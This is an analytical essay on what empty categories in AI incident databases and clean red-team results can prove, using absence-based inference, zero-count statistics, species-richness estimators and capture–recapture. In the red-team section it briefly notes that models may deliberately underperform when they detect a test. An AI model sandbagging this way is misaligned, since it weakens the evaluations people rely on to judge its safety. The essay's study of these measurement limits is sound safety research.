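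| Reliable coverage | That source reliably uncovers and publishes such facts | Reporters cover deaths linked to chatbots but not slow dependency |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and report | Pupils have used an AI tutor for two months, and the damage takes two years to show |
| Silence | The person drawing the conclusion has not come across a report | She has read about a case under another heading and forgotten it |
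| Receptivity | She would have come across a report if there had been one | She relies on a chart of CSET's annotations, which ended in June 2024 |

Bayruns García's main example is a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s. A colleague tells him that the police keep stopping black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the story from him. The same paper could still be an excellent guide to whether a sports team has moved to another city, so a reader has to judge its coverage one subject at a time. Likewise, if the AIID lists no credit scoring incidents from a country whose newspapers few contributors read, its good coverage of self-driving car crashes is no reason to think none happened there.

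On Goldberg's account, a person also needs some grasp of how well the sources work before she is justified in relying on their lack of reports. An analyst who has never looked into how a database collects its reports may be right that a harm is absent, but only by luck.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, describe the ideal case. In some fields, for a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on a given source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. In those fields, having no evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. Reporting of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft comes close to this ideal, but reporting of inadequate chatbot replies to suicidal users falls far short of it.

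### How much silence counts

A lack of reports is some evidence against a harm if reports are even slightly likelier when the harm is real than when it is not. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false as a general rule, although the evidence can be too slight to act on. Donald Rumsfeld used the slogan to answer critics of the Iraq war when he was US defence secretary. Pedersen and Kallestrup think he had no good grounds for using it, and they refer readers to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who analyses the slogan in terms of probability.

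A count of zero can be strong or weak evidence, as the two invented harms from the discussion of the six filters show. From 10,000 occurrences, the expected number of records was 156 for the first harm and 0.6 for the second. If cases reach the database independently, the chance of getting no records at all is about e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. For the first harm that chance is practically zero, so an empty category would all but rule out 10,000 occurrences. For the second it is about 55%. If a researcher starts with even odds between the second harm happening on this scale and never happening, an empty category should only lower the probability that it is happening to a little over 35%.

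### The rule of three

Medical statisticians often face the same problem when a new treatment has caused no complications so far. They use a shortcut known as the rule of three. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a count of zero leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve:

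1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a count of zero would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* an upper 95% confidence bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, and limited it to series of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. If none of them has a cardiac arrest, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

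The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Quigley and colleagues therefore propose 2/(5*n) as a best estimate. They apply it to a hospital that changed how it treats sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives a rate of 0.8%, compared with a national rate of 1%, and they take this as a sign that the new procedure reduced the risk. That seems too generous, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing no such deaths in 50 patients.

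The rule also depends on the trials being independent, and uses of an AI system often are not. If a million people use the same version of a model, a fault in that version affects all of them. A million uses of one version in one week therefore provide less evidence than a million uses spread across many versions and settings.

### Adding exposure and inclusion probability

In a hospital series, somebody checks every patient, but an incident database depends on cases reaching it. Let *N* be the exposure and *r* the inclusion probability. Each occasion then produces a record with probability *p* × *r*. Putting that product into the rule of three gives *pr* ≤ 3/*N*, so the upper bound on the rate of harm is

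*p* ≤ 3/(*Nr*).

Suppose that people have used a system ten million times and a database holds no record of a particular harm:

| Inclusion probability (*r*) | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Past occurrences that could have gone unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 per million uses | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 per million | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 per million | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 300 per million | about 3,000 |
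| Unknown | No bound | No bound |

If every case becomes a record, as in the first row, an empty category proves that there have been no cases. It doesn't prove that the rate is zero, because a harm that occurs once in ten million uses could easily not have occurred in the first ten million. When *r* is small, the difference between no cases so far and a rate of zero hardly matters, and there could be as many as about 3/*r* unrecorded cases.

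That number does not depend on exposure. A researcher who knows *r* but not how many people use the system can still put an upper limit on the number of past cases, though not on the rate. Knowing *N* without *r* gives no limit on either. A company that reports ten million uses and no known harm has supplied *N* but not *r*, which could be one in ten or one in a million.

A minimum value for *r* is enough. If an audit showed that at least one case in a hundred becomes a record, the third row would give the worst case. A minimum for exposure works the same way. But the minimum for *r* has to come from the harm in question or a very similar one. A figure for viral chatbot outputs would make the upper bound for gradual dependency far too low.

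Reports can also be linked, because the first newspaper story about a new harm may lead other victims to recognise their own experience and other journalists to start looking. Almost no cases come out before that story, and many do afterwards. An average *r* over both periods would be too high for the period before the story, and the bound would be too low.

### Using what people already know

The rule of three ignores everything except the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this wastes information. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old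 one. Few doctors would think a risk that high is likely.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what somebody believed before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. Winkler and colleagues supposed that the new agent's risk would average 0.15%, like the old one's, with a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding 167 patients without a reaction gives 0.042 in 195, an average risk of about 0.02%. The new 95% upper limit is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

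The difference comes from the prior, which has unusual influence when the count is zero. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express ignorance, and the choice among them rarely matters much when data are plentiful. With a count of zero, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an upper limit of 1.8%, the same as the rule of three, while others give a limit close to zero. Winkler and colleagues also kept the expected risk at 0.15% and varied how firmly they held that belief. The upper limit moved a good deal but never went above 0.4%.

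A new kind of AI harm may have no equivalent of the old contrast agent, so the prior would be mostly opinion. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should show how it changes between a prior that a sceptic would accept and one that a worried expert would accept.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the worst-case bound as an input to other calculations, where it can make the result too optimistic. One of the three, James Smith, had a daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. Their best estimate of that rate gave a 5.3% chance of illness. The "cautious" upper bound gave less than 2%, because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness.

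Similarly, an editor who assumes the highest rate of false reports consistent with past experience will be too quick to dismiss the first real case in a category with no recorded incidents.

A Bayesian analysis also shows why a count of zero cannot distinguish a rare harm from a badly reported one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm is equally likely to be common or rare, and that reporting is equally likely to be good or bad. The four combinations each start at 25%. Only a common harm with good reporting would produce records, so a count of zero eliminates that combination and leaves the other three at a third each. The probability that the harm is common falls from 50% to 33%, and so does the probability that reporting is good. Further zero counts from the same reporting system would not change either figure. Distinguishing the two explanations requires separate information about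 the quality of reporting.

### What a clean test result is worth

Companies also test AI models for harms before anyone reports them. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, and a clean result means that every attempt failed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result should shift belief and defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can do so under a fixed testing budget.

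Her calculation compares two hypotheses about a model, one in which it produces harm at a given rate and a safer one in which it does so at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model has the higher rate. AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts, gives these results when none of the prompts succeeds:

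| Higher rate of harm | Evidence from a clean result | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits | 6.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 bits | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits | 49.9% | 460,514 |

Finding zero failures in a test is strong evidence against a common failure but practically worthless as evidence against a rare one. Safety benchmarks therefore prove something, but passing them doesn't prove a model safe. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that is feasible to test. Within that limit, a count of zero cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a rate that still matters for a system with hundreds of millions of users.

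The evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator would need 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but more than 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, one harmful output in 520 prompts provides almost one bit of evidence, about 266 times as much as zero harmful outputs would. At 1 in 100, one harmful output favours the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five. One reproducible failure is enough to show that the model can produce the harm at all, whereas finding none is very weak evidence that it can't. The same applies to a harm category with no recorded incidents, where a single sound record would be enough to show that the harm has occurred.

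Adding prompts is usually an inefficient way to get better evidence. A test gives stronger evidence when its results differ more between safe and unsafe models, a property Kaur calls discrimination. Suppose a team of skilled testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would also break the safe model 85% of the time, five failed attempts together give only 2.92 bits. These percentages are illustrative. Measuring how often a procedure breaks an unsafe model requires trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that companies almost never report the result. She also notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which makes a clean result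 weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The same reasoning applies to incident records. Adding 5,000 articles from newspapers that never cover a harm makes a database larger, but finding no reports remains about as likely as before, whether or not the harm is real. A survey of 500 users who would probably mention the harm if they had experienced it could be much better evidence. Broadening what counts as an event can also help. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who also flags borderline outputs, raises the rate of countable events and can make a rare harm detectable in a feasible test. Including near misses in a database has a similar benefit, since they may be far more common than injuries.

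Even a large and discriminating test covers only the conditions it samples. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Finding no harm under one set of conditions puts no upper limit on harm under another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. For example, a count of zero among adults who use a chatbot at work is poor evidence about harm to teenagers who talk to it at night.

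### Harms that remove the people who would report them

The historical record can't contain a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on it. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that risk estimates based on past frequencies are therefore systematically too low for such events. On this view, the fact that an asteroid has never wiped out humanity is little evidence that one won't, because anyone able to check would find the same thing.

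Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument. The intuition behind it is like that of a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but she learns nothing from this about small ones, because the net could not have held them. Now suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The big holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, yet the right conclusion differs. Thomas argues that a person should reason from all the evidence they have, and that the fact that they could not have had different evidence is unimportant in itself.

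For humanity, that evidence includes having survived for a long time. Thomas uses a model in which a supervolcano may erupt before each generation and each eruption may end all life. Suppose nine in ten eruptions are fatal, and the survivors find traces of ten eruptions in the past 100 generations. If they treat their survival as given and ask only what survivors would typically see, they estimate an eruption rate of about 53% per generation, because most histories with many eruptions left no survivors. The shadow argument relies on this effect.

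But the chance of lasting 100 generations would have been about 1 in 10²⁸ with a rate of 53%, and about 8 in 100,000 with a rate of 10%. Survival is therefore very strong evidence for the lower rate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out and that the best estimate is the observed frequency of 10%. He argues that a Martian watching the Earth, who would exist whatever happened there, should also settle on a rate close to the observed one, and he sees no good reason for the survivors to disagree with her.

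The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas has the better argument, since ignoring survival means ignoring a fact that some hypotheses make far more likely than others. His conclusion offers little reassurance about AI, however, because ChatGPT came out only four years ago. Even if each year since then counts as an independent trial, four years without extinction rule out only annual risks above about 53%, at the 95% level. AI systems also change so quickly that the first of those years may be weak evidence about the coming one.

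A less extreme version of the problem is more relevant to incident databases. A companion chatbot might lead lonely users to cut off the friends and relatives who would have noticed that something was wrong. An AI agent might damage a small firm's accounts so badly that the firm closes and its staff scatter before anyone investigates. In both cases the harm leaves no witnesses to report it, but it doesn't affect the researcher who later searches the database. She would be there whether such cases were common or non-existent, so her existence is not evidence about how often they occur. Her position is like that of the woman with the ordinary net rather than the survivors of the supervolcano. For these harms the inclusion probability may be close to zero, which would make the bound of 3/(*Nr*) useless however large the exposure is.

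### Incident counts in a treaty on frontier AI

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty that caps the computing power companies may use to train a model, and asks what should allow the parties to raise the cap. One possible condition is a count of zero AI-related incidents. Companies could still deploy systems at least as powerful as today's, so harm from those systems would suggest that raising the cap was premature. Finke writes that an absence of incidents would be "weak evidence" that relaxing the treaty was more appropriate than people had thought.

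He objects that somebody who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause incidents on purpose and, more importantly, that an absence of incidents under the restrictions may not show that unrestricted development would be safe.

The second objection looks decisive for the most dangerous harms. Systems above the cap would not exist, so there would be no exposure to them and no incidents to report. A clean record would be about equally likely whether those systems would turn out safe or catastrophic, which in Kaur's terms means a likelihood ratio close to 1. The record would be better evidence on the narrower question of whether governments and companies can control the systems they already have.

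It is doubtful that this condition deserves the "high" verifiability rating Finke gives it, which means that the parties could tell unambiguously whether it had been met. They could easily agree that a database contains no incidents, but they would also have to agree on how many incidents never reached it. Companies that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to settle complaints privately, and a government could weaken its reporting rules. Either would lower the inclusion probability, so fewer incidents would be recorded even if AI systems were no safer.

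A total of zero is also unrealistic. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A workable condition would have to name specific kinds of serious harm, set minimums for exposure and inclusion probability, and let the parties audit both. Finke himself proposes a five-year agreement, which does not rely on incident counts, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to address preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.

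## Estimating how many harm types remain unseen

A count of zero in a named category covers only one kind of harm. A policymaker may also want to know how many kinds are missing from the records, including kinds that have no category. Biologists have worked on this problem since the early 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the number of species that exist from the number that the next expedition will find. In software, this is the difference between how many bugs a program has and how many its users will run into next year.

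Statisticians can estimate how many harm types remain unseen by treating each incident as a butterfly caught in a survey and each harm type as a species. Nearly all the information comes from the rarest recorded types. A type with 300 recorded incidents was almost certain to turn up, but a type with only one could easily have had none, so the number of types with one incident gives a rough idea of how many were missed.

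### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

The unseen mass is the probability that the next record belongs to a type not yet in the sample. The standard estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of records. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces this estimate to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

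This works because a record removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its type will be missing from the remaining records only if it was the sole example of that type, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* records.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) illustrates unseen mass with an alphabet of four letters, *a* to *d*. If three draws give *b*, *c*, *b*, the unseen mass is the combined probability of *a* and *d*. Only *c* appeared exactly once in the three draws, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 1/3. If the draws give *a*, *b*, *c*, the estimate is 1, which is too high unless *d* is almost certain to be drawn. The method is poor for tiny samples, but its average bias is never more than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of draws.

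Suppose a database holds 1,460 incidents, as the AIID did when Mengesha and colleagues wrote about it. Reviewers have found 60 types of harm, of which 20 appear once and 10 appear twice. These three counts are invented. The unseen mass is 20/1,460, or about 1.4%, so roughly one new incident in 73 should be of a new type. The typical error is about 0.4 percentage points, based on a formula from Rajaraman and colleagues.

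The Good–Toulmin estimator uses the same counts to predict how many new harm types will appear in the next batch of incidents. For a batch *r* times the size of the present collection, the estimate is *r* × *f*₁ − *r*² × *f*₂ + *r*³ × *f*₃ and so on, where *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the numbers of types seen twice and three times. Another 146 incidents (*r* = 0.1) should therefore add about 1.9 new types. Eriksson shows that this estimator is close to the best available for batches up to the size of the present collection. For much larger batches, it becomes too erratic to use.

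### A lower bound on the number of missing types

An unseen mass of 1.4% could belong to one missing type or to hundreds of very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao showed that the number of missing types is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). In the example, this is 20²/(2 × 10) = 20, so there are at least 80 types, including the 60 in the database.

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, derive the formula from the simplest case, in which rare types are all equally likely to turn up. Let λ be the expected number of records for each, and *f*₀ the number of types with no records:

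1. The number of types seen once, divided by the number never seen, is about λ. So *f*₁/*f*₀ ≈ λ.
2. The number seen twice, divided by the number seen once, is about λ/2. So *f*₂/*f*₁ ≈ λ/2.
3. Combining the two gives *f*₀ ≈ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

In the example, the number of harm types recorded twice is half the number recorded once, so λ is 1. The number of types with no records is therefore about the same as the number with one.

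Real harms are not equally common. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove that differences between types can only raise the expected number of missing types above the formula's value, so the formula gives a lower bound. That bound can be far below the true number. Suppose there are also 1,000 extremely rare harms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having reached the database so far. About one of them will have been recorded, which raises *f*₁ to 21 and the bound from 20 to 22, although 999 more types are missing. The estimate of the unseen mass also hardly changes, which is correct because all 1,000 harms together produce only about one record in 1,460.

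A standard confidence interval for the example runs from 7 to 59 missing types. The true number could be higher than 59, because the interval allows for chance in which incidents were recorded but not for a long tail of very rare harms like the 1,000 above. *Estimating the number of classes* shows that, in a widely used family of models, confidence intervals for the number of types must be one-sided, with a lower limit but no upper limit.

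Schmitz and Rahmann also tested the methods on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao's formula was among the most accurate of the simple estimators, but it greatly underestimated the number of species when the sample was only 1% to 5% of the population or when many species were rare. Harm types probably resemble these cases, since a few kinds, such as deepfake scams, account for a large share of incidents.

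The estimate also depends on correctly labelling the harm types that have a single record. If ten of the 20 in the example were labelling mistakes, *f*₁ would be 10 and the bound would fall from 20 to 5. Such mistakes are likely. When two coders independently sorted child-related incidents for Jiao and colleagues, their agreement on harm categories was 0.73, below the 0.80 usually required for firm conclusions. Biologists who sequence DNA often delete all species seen once because many are sequencing errors, but that also removes the information the formula needs. Having a second reviewer check every type with a single record would be better, and in the example would mean reading only 20 incidents.

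An incident can involve several types of harm, whereas a butterfly belongs to only one species. Chao and Colwell describe a version of the earlier formula that treats each incident like a trap that may hold several species. It uses the numbers of types found in exactly one and exactly two incidents, and multiplies the earlier formula by (*T* − 1)/*T*, where *T* is the number of incidents. With 1,460 incidents, this correction is negligible.

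A more serious problem is that these methods assume incidents are independent. Jiao and colleagues list dependence between incidents on the same platform as one of the threats to their results. If one scandal produces three incident records for a new harm, that harm no longer counts as rare, and the estimate of unseen harm types falls without justification. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which all the animals live in a single cave, so an expedition discovers either all of them or none. No estimator can predict that discovery. AI agents may be a similar case, because their arrival made several kinds of harm possible at once, and no one could have estimated how many from earlier incident counts.

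### When the list of categories is fixed

The number of named harms that occur can't exceed the fixed number of categories in a taxonomy. Eren, Chao and colleagues (2012) dealt with the same limit in archaeology in *Estimating the Richness of a Population When the Maximum Number of Classes Is Fixed*. They sorted stone tools from seven sites near the Great Lakes by three features with three, six and six possible values, which gives 108 possible classes. Some of those combinations might never have existed, just as a taxonomy may have a category for a harm that never happens.

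One site had 33 tools in 20 classes, with 14 classes seen once and two seen twice. Chao's formula estimated a total of 69 classes, with a confidence interval from 31 to 241, although only 108 were possible. The researchers' method cuts off the distribution at that maximum, which narrowed the interval to 30 to 104. The estimate stayed at 69 because knowing the maximum doesn't improve it.

Suppose the 60 types in the invented database belong to a taxonomy of 90 categories, leaving 30 empty. Chao's formula suggests that at least 20 of the 30 correspond to harms that do occur. An interval that accounts for the limit of 90 runs from 6 to 29. This would be a good reason not to dismiss the empty categories as imaginary, but it would rule out little else. The estimate also covers only harms that the taxonomy names.

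Some surveys record only whether a species appeared once or more than once, so *f*₂, the number of species seen exactly twice, is unknown. *Seen once or more than once* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2017) shows how to estimate *f*₂ from the other counts and a species list. This method could help with an incident database whose published charts combine all categories with two or more cases.

### How finely to divide harms

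The number of missing types depends heavily on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with data for training machine-learning models. The paper measures how often the situations a model encounters in use have too few training examples, by adding up the probability of every situation with fewer than τ examples. At τ = 1, this is the ordinary unseen mass. A higher threshold also includes situations that have some examples, but fewer than τ.

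One of their datasets came from two people wearing motion sensors, and the researchers divided the recordings into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 situations. Adding sensor tilt raised the number to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. Each finer division of the same data increased the share of windows in thinly covered situations.

Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lies in situations with fewer than five examples. They found this both in a second set of sensor data, divided more finely still, and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. However, they calculated the figure from the raw share of records in each situation, not with the Good–Turing formula. Using raw shares gives situations with no examples a probability of zero, so the 95% covers only situations seen one to four times. The match between the two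 datasets is also weak evidence of a general rule, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the sensor data.

The effect of finer categories is real all the same, and would be just as strong for harms. Here are four ways of sorting the same 1,460 incidents, again with invented counts:

| Way of sorting | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Missing types, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
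| Broad harms | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Specific harms | 60 | 20 | 10 | 1.4% | 20 |
| Specific harms by victim and setting | 500 | 300 | 80 | 21% | 563 |
| Every incident as its own type | 1,460 | 1,460 | 0 | 100% | About 1.1 million |

(Chao's formula fails when no type appears twice, so the first and last rows use the standard replacement, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2.)

None of these rows gives the true number. A claim that "20 harm types are missing" is meaningless without the list of categories behind it, and anyone who wants a reassuring answer can get one by merging categories. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents into 41 harms under 12 headings and found one harm, "overburdening ecosystems", missing from the earlier work they reviewed. If they had used only broad headings, they might have filed this harm under one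 of them without noticing that it was new.

A sensible rule is to fix the list of harm types before counting and to separate two harms only if somebody would respond to them differently. Voice-cloning fraud against banks and against grandparents might deserve two types because the safeguards differ, but the day of the week on which fraud occurs would not justify separate types.

### Using the overlap between databases

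Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose database A has 100 cases of a harm, database B has 80, and 40 cases are in both, so A has half of B's cases. If appearing in B makes a case no more or less likely to appear in A, then A should have about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 200. The two databases contain 140 different cases, so about 60 are missing from both. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of cases in both.

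AI incident databases break the condition because they draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose 1,000 cases occurred and newspapers covered 200 of them. Database A picks up half of the covered cases and B picks up 40%, independently of each other. A then has 100 cases, B has 80, and the expected overlap is 40, as before. The estimate of 200 is correct for covered cases but misses the other 800.

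Even among published stories, some are much more likely than others to reach every database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A failure at Google may well appear in all three databases, while one at a small lender may appear in none. This inflates the overlap between databases, which makes the estimated number of missing cases too low.

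Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If researchers recognised only 20 of the 40 shared cases, their estimate would double to 400. Matching entries would be hard because, as Mengesha and colleagues found, the AIID sometimes groups closely related events under one title and the OECD's monitor tends to record broad narratives alongside single incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pools 9,705 entries without removing duplicates between the databases, so its total can't be used to work out how many cases they share.

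Lists from different kinds of sources would work better. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. If the OECD labels the source of each record, researchers could compare the legal records with the news reports. Because journalists report on lawsuits and lawyers follow the news, the two would still not be fully independent.

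The same idea can apply to harm types. Chao developed one version of her bound for animals caught on several occasions, and databases can replace the occasions. If 12 harm types appeared in exactly one of three databases and six in exactly two, the bound would be (2/3) × 12²/(2 × 6), or eight types missing from all three. Shared news sources would probably make this figure too low as well.

Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing, Chao or capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The nearest work is probably *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which models the delay between an event and its report to estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been reported. This corrects the counts for known kinds of incident but does not estimate how many kinds have no recorded incidents.

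Much of the necessary data exists. Li and colleagues published their coding of all 499 incidents, and Jiao and colleagues published theirs for 1,331, but neither set is ideal. Li and colleagues recorded only the two most severe harms in each incident, so a mild harm that always accompanies worse ones would be missing from their data. When a report was unclear, they also coded the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong. A harm type whose only record rests on such an assumption may never have occurred, but it would still add to *f*₁.

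### Harms that never reach the records

All these methods estimate what the same reporting process would show if it ran for longer. A harm type with an inclusion probability of zero never appears in the reports, so it adds nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂. The invented example could have a hundred such harm types, and the estimates would still be 1.4% and 20.

Collecting more incidents in the same way would eventually make the list of harm types appear complete, even though it would still lack most harms that build up over years. As the database grew, each type it could capture would gather more records, and *f*₁ would shrink towards zero.

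Adding a new kind of source, such as court records or user surveys, might reveal some of the missing types. If editors found a dozen types there that they had never found in news stories, they would know that the earlier estimate was too narrow. The new estimate would still cover only harms that the expanded collection process could find.

The estimates also don't depend on how bad a harm is. A type seen once adds one to *f*₁ whether it killed someone or embarrassed them. Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that gives dangerous situations more weight, and in their example a fall counts five times as much as walking. But people can only assign weights to situations they have already identified. In the taxonomy of 90 categories, Chao's formula suggests that at least 20 of the 30 empty ones are real harms, but it doesn't identify which ones.

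## How classifiers create and hide empty categories

Estimates such as Chao's are calculated from labelled incidents, and a language model now assigns many of the labels in the larger incident collections. A model that correctly rejects 98% of irrelevant reports can still put more than two dozen false cases into a category that should be empty. It can also leave a category empty that should have cases, by filing them all under a similar harm.

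### From a report to a label

To sort incidents with a language model, a developer writes a prompt containing the reports, the categories and their definitions, and an instruction to choose a category. The developer's software stores the model's answer as the incident's label. In the pipeline Mylius built for the MIT tracker, the first call to the model listed the harms, and the second rated their severity from that list alone. The pipeline also stored a short justification for every decision.

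The first call tends to leave out a harm that has no category. If the model omitted the patient's distress in the AI scribe story because none of the old categories fitted, the second call could not recover it. The pipeline can also record harms wrongly. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and an error of one point is enough to turn a "negligible" harm into the first recorded case of its type.

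Other studies add safeguards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a model classify each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. *RiskNet* (2026) had a model propose labels for 2,285 incidents, then had experts review and correct the labels.

Tests of these pipelines mostly cover common harms. In its ten-incident pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative also compared eight models with the two human reviewers. It drew one incident from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five taxonomies, but only after the team revised one of the prompts using the same ten incidents. Mengesha and colleagues checked their pipeline on two topics, injuries from autonomous vehicles and chatbots. Both results are encouraging for categories with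 plenty of cases, but neither test could show how a model treats an empty category, because such a category has no incidents to test.

### When the right label is missing

The MIT pilot required models to pick one category in each taxonomy, so a model had to give a wrong answer if no category fit.

Models used to choose a wrong label even when they could reject every label on the list. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested several models on matching bank customers' questions to 77 possible topics. GPT-4 chose the correct topic 69% of the time when it was listed. When the researchers replaced the correct topic with "none-of-them", GPT-4 chose that option less than 2% of the time. On a children's reading test with four options, it did so 80% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A long list of similar labels seems to be much harder to reject than a short one,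 and harm taxonomies often have dozens of labels.

Newer models are generally far better at this. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) tested whether models recognise customer requests that match none of a company's configured topics. Gemini-3.8-Flash recognised 85% of them and Qwen-3.8-27B 81%. Some specialised decision models, which are built to choose among fixed options, detected only 6% to 27%, even though the best of them beat both language models on requests that did match a topic. A developer who chose a classifier for its accuracy on known categories could therefore get one that rarely detects requests outside them.

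An explicit out-of-scope label helps, but classifiers that use one still make mistakes. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier with such a label caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 queries that belonged to a category. Suppose the same error rates held for a database of 1,460 incidents, ten of which involve an unnamed harm. The out-of-scope pile would contain about nine of those ten and 31 ordinary incidents. The label would still be useful, because someone could read those 40 reports in a day or two and find the nine.

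When a classifier has no label for a type of case, it puts those cases under another label. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Another model judged whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service in each conversation. The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of which described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The rubric had no category for either kind of fault, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

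Of the 125 conversations with notes, 121 counted against brand voice, but a keyword check found only one note that was about tone. Anyone reading only the scores would have concluded that the agent's main problem was its tone and that it never mishandled an order. Incidents can be misfiled in the same way, so that a harm with no category makes a named one look more common than it is. Zhang and colleagues could find the error because the system had kept the judge's notes. If an incident database stored only the final label, its readers couldn't check for such errors this way.

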